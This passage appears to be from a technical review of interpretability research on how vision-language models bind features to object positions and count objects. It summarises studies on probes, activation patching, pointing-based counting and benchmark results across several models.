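In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked whether the vision transformer or the language model produces the position signal. They showed models three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, what colour the square to the left of the green one was. When they patched the last token of Qwen2-VL-7B, they found the same sequence as Assouel and colleagues, with the object's place in the order at layers 20 to 22 and its colour in later layers.

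Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the vision transformer's output tokens, and the probes identified an object's place in the row or column almost perfectly. When the researchers applied the probes to the background in a picture of a row of squares, the probes also labeled the empty patches above and below the left square "left", dividing the picture into vertical strips.

When the researchers exchanged the tokens of the left and right squares with those from another picture, the answer did not change reliably. When they also exchanged the surrounding strips, the answer switched to the colour of the other square.

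This seems to conflict with the finding that position IDs are on the object's own patches. But Assouel and colleagues changed only the keys, in the layers that retrieve features, while Cui and colleagues replaced whole tokens. In the first case, the background still supplied the original order. The questions also differed, since one study identified the object by its shape and the other by its relation to another object.

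When Cui and colleagues removed the order from the vision transformer's tokens, the language model partly compensated. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in the middle layers then did change the answer, so the language model had built its own order information on the objects' tokens. A researcher who edits only a dog's patches may therefore miss information about the dog that the surrounding patches contain.

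Strengthening the signal corrected some mistakes on photographs. Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to every image token and asked the models whether one object in a COCO photograph was left or right of another, or above or below it. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% in Gemma 3 4B and from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B. Random directions raised it only to 57% and 65%. The researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each question to get these figures, which helps both kinds of direction, but the gains persisted when they set the strength on separate data.

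### Objects that touch or overlap

If a model uses an object's location as its identity, it should have the most difficulty with objects whose locations are hard to separate. Feng and Steinhardt's finding that similar IDs cause confusion is consistent with this. Large tokens add to the problem: in Qwen2-VL, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so two objects that touch often share a token, and one key may have to represent two IDs.

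Relative position IDs should make this less serious when objects touch side by side, because one is still on the left and the other on the right. But the model can only assign "left" and "right" after it has separated the two objects, and the grouping signal in vision transformers sometimes merges neighbours of the same kind. A small circle in the middle of a large square is harder, since neither is to the left of or above the other.

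The experiments that established position IDs did not test this prediction. Assouel and colleagues placed their synthetic objects apart on a grid. Their photorealistic scenes of two animals included shadows and occlusion, but they kept one animal clearly on the left and the other on the right. Changing the position IDs in these scenes steered the answer more than 79% of the time for all three types of head and all seven models, at the best settings they found. The mechanism thus works in realistic pictures, but the result does not show what happens when two animals stand in almost the same place.

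The indirect evidence is mixed. Cui and colleagues also tested photographs in which one object was on, under, in front of or behind another, so the objects often touched or overlapped in the image. Strengthening the position signal corrected 53% to 68% of the errors, which suggests that the signal is still usable for objects close together. But the question was about the relation between two objects, not which features belonged to which object. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which vision-language models do worse in cluttered scenes, but those scenes have more objects as well as less space between them.

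A direct test would keep the same objects and gradually move them together, from several tokens apart to touching and then overlapping. If models tell objects apart by location, they should swap the objects' colours more often as the gap closes, even while both objects remain fully recognisable.

### Newer and larger models

The detailed experiments used only one model, a Qwen2-VL with about 7 billion parameters. Assouel and colleagues found the same main result, location first and features later, in models from 3 to 32 billion parameters. In five of the seven models, position IDs taken from the caption task also improved answers to questions about spatial relations. The other two, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, already answered almost all of these questions correctly.

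Cui and colleagues studied both Qwen2-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models answered all the questions about synthetic objects correctly, but on composite photographs the newer model scored 88% and the older one 73%. Size alone does not explain such differences, because Pixtral-12B answered only 55% of the questions about coloured squares correctly. Size did help within the Qwen2-VL family, where the 7-billion-parameter version was close to perfect on the COCO questions and the 2-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

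Reasoning in writing before answering did not reliably help the small models. It made Qwen2-VL-2B more accurate but Gemma 3 4B less accurate, and it turned about three times as many correct answers into wrong ones as strengthening the position signal did. Models trained extensively to reason may respond differently.

Some of the process can also develop inside a vision transformer. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes one that receives the question along with the image. Its middle layer separates scenes that contain the object the question is about from scenes that don't, a later layer distinguishes the individual objects, and the final layer groups the scenes by answer.

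Larger models may also rely on more than position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine language models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they use position reliably for items near the beginning or end of a text. For items in the middle, the position signal becomes diffuse, and two other mechanisms provide a sharper signal. If vision-language models behave the same way, position IDs would be least reliable for objects in the middle of a crowded scene, and patching only the position signal would miss part of how the model tells objects apart.

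Campbell and colleagues recorded binding errors in commercial models whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect, while the evidence for position IDs comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The shared dependence on feature overlap makes a common cause likely, but a much larger model could make the same errors through a different mechanism.

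## Counting: in one pass, or one object at a time

The commercial models that Campbell and colleagues tested counted badly beyond about five objects, and people who only glance at a picture have a similar limit. But given time, people can count fifty objects without a mistake, because they switch to a different method.

### How people count

Most people can see at a glance whether there are one, two, three or four things in front of them. Psychologists call this *subitizing*. With more things, a glance gives only an estimate, which becomes less precise as the number grows. To get the exact number, people attend to the items one after another and keep a tally.

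Children have to learn to count objects one at a time. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Give the Model a Finger*, and much of it builds on a 1978 book by Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel. A correct count gives each item exactly one number word, uses the words in a fixed order and takes the last word as the total. The child can count the items in any order and get the same total. Children who know the routine still lose their place in large or untidy groups. They do better when they touch or point at each item, and when the items are arranged in rows.

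Psychologists disagree about whether subitizing and estimating are separate abilities. Lana Trick and Zenon Pylyshyn attributed subitizing to a stage of vision that can handle only a few items. Samuel Cheyette and Steven Piantadosi later derived both abilities from one system that can take in only a limited amount of information at a time. If they are right, a network that counts well up to four and badly after that need not have a special mechanism for small numbers either.

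### Small counts in a single pass

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, gave three open vision-language models images with one to ten objects and asked for only the number, so the models had to answer without first writing out a list of the objects. The images showed black dots on white, small coloured polygons on white, or realistic scenes made by an image generator.

| Model | Black dots | Coloured polygons | Generated photographs |
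|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1% | 33.3% | 54.3% |

People make no mistakes on such images if they take their time. Most of the Qwen models' errors were small. When counting dots, Qwen2.5-VL was off by at most one 96% of the time.

Qwen2.5-VL's low score on polygons seems to conflict with the finding of Campbell and colleagues that models count best when every object has its own colour and shape, but the two kinds of image differ in more than the variety of their objects. Che and colleagues put each dot in the centre of a 28 by 28 pixel cell in an invisible grid, and Qwen2.5-VL turns each 28 by 28 pixel area into one token. Every dot is therefore centred in its own token, so the number of dots equals the number of tokens that contain one.

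The polygons were placed at random. A shape 16 pixels across, about the size of these polygons, fits inside a single token only about 18% of the time ((12/28)²), so most polygons spread over two or more tokens. The model then has to group the pieces of each polygon, which it never has to do for the dots.

The variety among the polygons is also limited. They have three to six sides, so a picture with ten of them must repeat shapes, and a pentagon this small looks much like a hexagon. The other two models don't show the same pattern either. Qwen3-VL did almost as well on polygons as on dots, and LLaVA did better on polygons. A test of variety alone would need identical and varied shapes of the same size in the same places.

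### From the image tokens to the answer

To locate the count in the network, Che and colleagues used activation patching on 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of dots but had the same layout. For example, they ran Qwen2.5-VL on a picture of three dots, replaced the activations of one group of tokens at one layer with those from a picture of five, and checked whether the answer changed to "five".

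Until about layer 15 of 28, replacing the image tokens reliably changed the answer, while replacing the words of the question had almost no effect. After that, the image tokens quickly lost influence. The last prompt token gained influence, which peaked at layer 23. The researchers also used the model's output layer to translate this token's activations into words. The correct number entered the ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26 and became the most likely at layers 27 and 28. The same shift occurred in Qwen3-VL and a third model, InternVL3.5. In LLaVA-1.5, which counted least accurately, the image tokens lost influence but the last prompt token did not take over.

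Replacing all the image tokens in an early layer is almost the same as showing the model the other picture, so the answer should change regardless of whether those tokens encode a number, a set of separate dots or just a map of dark patches. The experiment shows at which layer the answer stops depending on the image tokens, but not what form the information takes before that.

By patching attention heads one at a time, researchers identified 43 of the model's 784 heads (5.5%) as important for counting. Some, mainly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and seem to turn its contents into a number. When the researchers translated the output of one such head into words, the top result was the Chinese character for "three". A few heads in layer 26 attend very little to the objects and combine information from earlier layers. The output of one matched the correct count 77% of the time. Another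 head in that layer produced "1" whenever any object was in view, so it signals only that something is present. How the heads get from a set of dots to a number is still unknown.

### When a probe finds the count too easily

Che and colleagues warn that a linear probe can read the count from simple images with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed them. Because of how the dots are laid out, a probe can get the number right by adding up "there is a dot here" over all the positions, or by adding up the black pixels. The warning is partly aimed at a 2025 study by Alghisi and colleagues that traced counting errors to the model's last layer.

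Che and colleagues trained a probe whose accuracy was low in the early layers and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. This seems to contradict the warning, but the two probes work on different inputs. Theirs received the *average* of only the tokens that lie on objects, and averaging discards the number of identical tokens. It could therefore fail in the early layers even though all the dots were there to be added up. The later rise suggests that by then the tokens on each object also carry some information about the total.

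Training can improve counting in a single pass. Che and colleagues trained the models on 8,000 images of dots and polygons with one to ten objects. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on the generated photographs, and from 58.8% to 64.2% on PixMo-Count, a set of real photographs with two to ten objects. More than half of each gain came from ordinary training on the right answers. The rest came from rewarding attention to the objects' centres and sharpening attention in the heads that matter for counting.

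Some of the improvement carried over to larger numbers. After the same training, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 35% to 48% on pictures of 11 to 20 dots and from 10% to 18% on pictures of 21 to 30. So it had not merely memorised the answers from one to ten, but it still got most of the larger numbers wrong.

### Pointing at each object in turn

A model can also count in steps by writing something down for each object. Molmo, an open vision-language model, was trained to write the coordinates of every object before giving the total. Haputhanthri and colleagues looked inside its 7-billion-parameter version and found that, as the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on the matching object, most closely at layer 19. Nobody had trained its attention directly to do this.

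Haputhanthri and colleagues then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, and the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. This effect also peaked at layer 19, where a small group of heads, which they call *search heads*, accounted for most of it. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Blocking even a few of them from attending to the image greatly reduced that model's accuracy, while blocking randomly chosen heads had little effect.

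The same replacements show how the model tracks which object comes next. Molmo visits objects in a regular order. If it is about to write the third object and the researchers give it the attention pattern for the sixth, it writes the sixth and goes on to the seventh, skipping the third, fourth and fifth. If it is about to write the sixth and receives the pattern for the third, it writes the third again but then returns to the sixth without repeating the fourth and fifth. When the researchers exchanged the two patterns, the model continued from the farthest object it had reached.

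Haputhanthri and colleagues describe this as a record of the objects already counted. It looks more like a marker of the place the model has reached than a list of counted objects, because the model never went back for the objects it had skipped. This marker may also be partly outside the activations, since the coordinates the model has already written stay in its text, where it can read them again.

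To test whether pointing teaches a model to count, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on scenes with up to ten objects and tested it on scenes with 11 to 15. A version that learned to point before answering generalised well to the larger numbers, and also to pictures whose objects were more or less varied than in training. A version trained to answer directly dropped to 0%. On real photographs, pointing also helped with larger numbers, but both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

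The same difference appeared in a search task. Both versions learned to find a single target, such as a blue H, among 49 distractors. When the test scenes contained many targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version still did well.

### Why pointing helps

The drop to 0% is probably due more to that training than to a general limit of single-pass counting. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, trained four models on one to nine objects and tested them on 10 to 18, and direct counting was still right 30% to 46% of the time. In Haputhanthri and colleagues' experiment, the direct-answer model saw only a picture with no question, and the right answer was always one of a handful of numbers, so it may have learned only to choose among them. A version with a full written question also did badly, however, so the missing question cannot be the whole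 reason. Haputhanthri and colleagues also adjusted all the model's weights, whereas Alghisi and colleagues trained a small add-on, which changes the original model less.

Alghisi and colleagues scored pointing both by the total that the model wrote after its points and by the number of points it made. The table gives the results for 10 to 18 objects on a plain background.

| Model | Direct answer | Points, then the model's own total | Number of points |
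|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

Most of the models could find the objects but not reliably give the correct total. The smallest one did worse when it added up its points than when it answered directly. In Gelman and Gallistel's terms, it gave each item one tag but did not take the last tag as the total. On real photographs of 11 to 20 objects, some stacked or partly hidden, counting the points was only 16% to 34% accurate, compared with 2% to 19% for direct answers.

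Most of the points were correct, but the complete set was correct in only 76% to 98% of the pictures, depending on the model. Three of the four models pointed more accurately on the left side of the image than on the right.

When Alghisi and colleagues trained the models to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates, accuracy on the larger numbers fell by 60 to 91 percentage points, so writing one mark per object is not enough. Haputhanthri and colleagues likewise found that pointing worked best when the model wrote a specific location just before describing each object. Choosing a location may force the model to select one object and then move on to the next.

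Once the coordinates are written out, the image matters much less, because the total comes from the text. When Alghisi and colleagues gave the models the correct coordinates with a black image, accuracy on one to nine objects changed by less than two points. When they removed one coordinate from the list, accuracy fell by more than 80 points, because the models did not use the image to find the missing object. A good score therefore shows that the model can find objects one by one, but not that its image tokens encode the number of objects or that it represents all the objects separately at the same time.

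### How current models count

Jia and colleagues tested nine models in October 2026, asking each only for the number of dots or objects in an image. For the dots, the table gives the largest number up to which a model stayed at least 80% accurate. The photographs contained either 8 to 80 objects or 2 to 10.

| Model | Dots | Photographs, 8–80 objects | Photographs, 2–10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
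| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 23% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 25% | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 11% | 62% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% | 74% |

Some of the ranges for dots are very uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's could be from 6 to 50, and Grok 4.20's from 3 to 20. Despite this uncertainty, the gap between the best and worst models is very large. It is smaller on photographs, where the best models got only about 20% right for 61 to 80 objects.

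Even a one-number answer may take more than one pass, because many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced about 480 tokens of it per question, and over 3,000 for pictures of 150 dots. The Qwen models produced none, and Claude Sonnet 5 almost none. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 mini's range fell from 7 dots to 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 7 to 4. Google doesn't let users switch it off for the two models with the widest range, so we can't tell from outside what their range would be in a single pass, though setting it to the minimum barely changed Gemini 3.7 Flash's results.

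A model that reasons step by step does not always count the objects, either. When Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to write out its steps, its range fell from 150 dots to 80. It gave 30 answers for pictures with 80 dots or more. In six, it tallied the dots row by row, and all six were right. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates, and only eight were right.

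The researchers also gave the models simple tools for placing numbered tags on the picture, zooming in, greying out objects they had counted or overlaying a grid. None of the tools could recognise anything, so the models had to do that themselves. Tagging mostly failed to help. On the photographs with few objects it raised four of the nine scores, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 66% to 79%, was clearly too large to be chance. GPT-5 mini often placed its tags far from the objects, and its score on the dots fell from 48% to 18%.

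In crowded photographs, models that point well mainly missed objects and rarely tagged one twice, much as children do. Their totals also seem to come from the tags. When the researchers secretly removed one correct tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of cases. But when they allowed only one tag at a time, the same model left about two thirds of the dots untagged and still gave the right total 85% of the time, so it must have had another way of getting the number.

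The order of counting also affected the weaker models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same total for 44% of the pictures when it tagged the objects from top to bottom and then from bottom to top, and for 65% when it repeated the same direction. For Gemini 3.7 Flash the figures were 86% and 87%, so direction made almost no difference.

General-purpose models now beat at least one specialised counting program, although Che and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that specialised methods undoubtedly count better. On the PixMo-Points photographs, *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports an average error of 16.7 objects for the specialised program CountGD++, compared with 4.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4. These averages don't show how often an answer was exactly right, and a few very crowded pictures can raise them a lot.

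### Counting things or counting appearances

Photographs with mirrors can test whether a model counts objects or only their appearances. If a photograph shows four cats and one of them also appears in a mirror, it contains five appearances of a cat but only four physical cats. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 546 photographs with mirrors or glass. For each kind of object in them, they wrote questions about how many appearances, physical objects and reflections there are, and how many objects appear both directly and in a mirror.

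Of 40 models tested at their highest reasoning settings, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, but it answered every question about a given kind of object correctly only 13.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 3.4% of the time, and five people averaged 96.0%. Gemini had more trouble working out which appearances belong to the same object than counting appearances. Its answers were off by 20% on average for the number of appearances, 27% for the number of objects, and 34% for questions about which appearances belong to the same object.

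Part of the difficulty lies in how the models use the information in their image tokens. When Lu and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B all the questions about one kind of object together instead of one at a time, the share of question sets it answered entirely correctly rose from 7.4% to 24.0%. The questions may have given some hints about the scene, for instance by mentioning objects visible only in a mirror. But the picture was the same both times, so the image tokens must already have contained some of the information that the model failed to use when it answered the questions separately.
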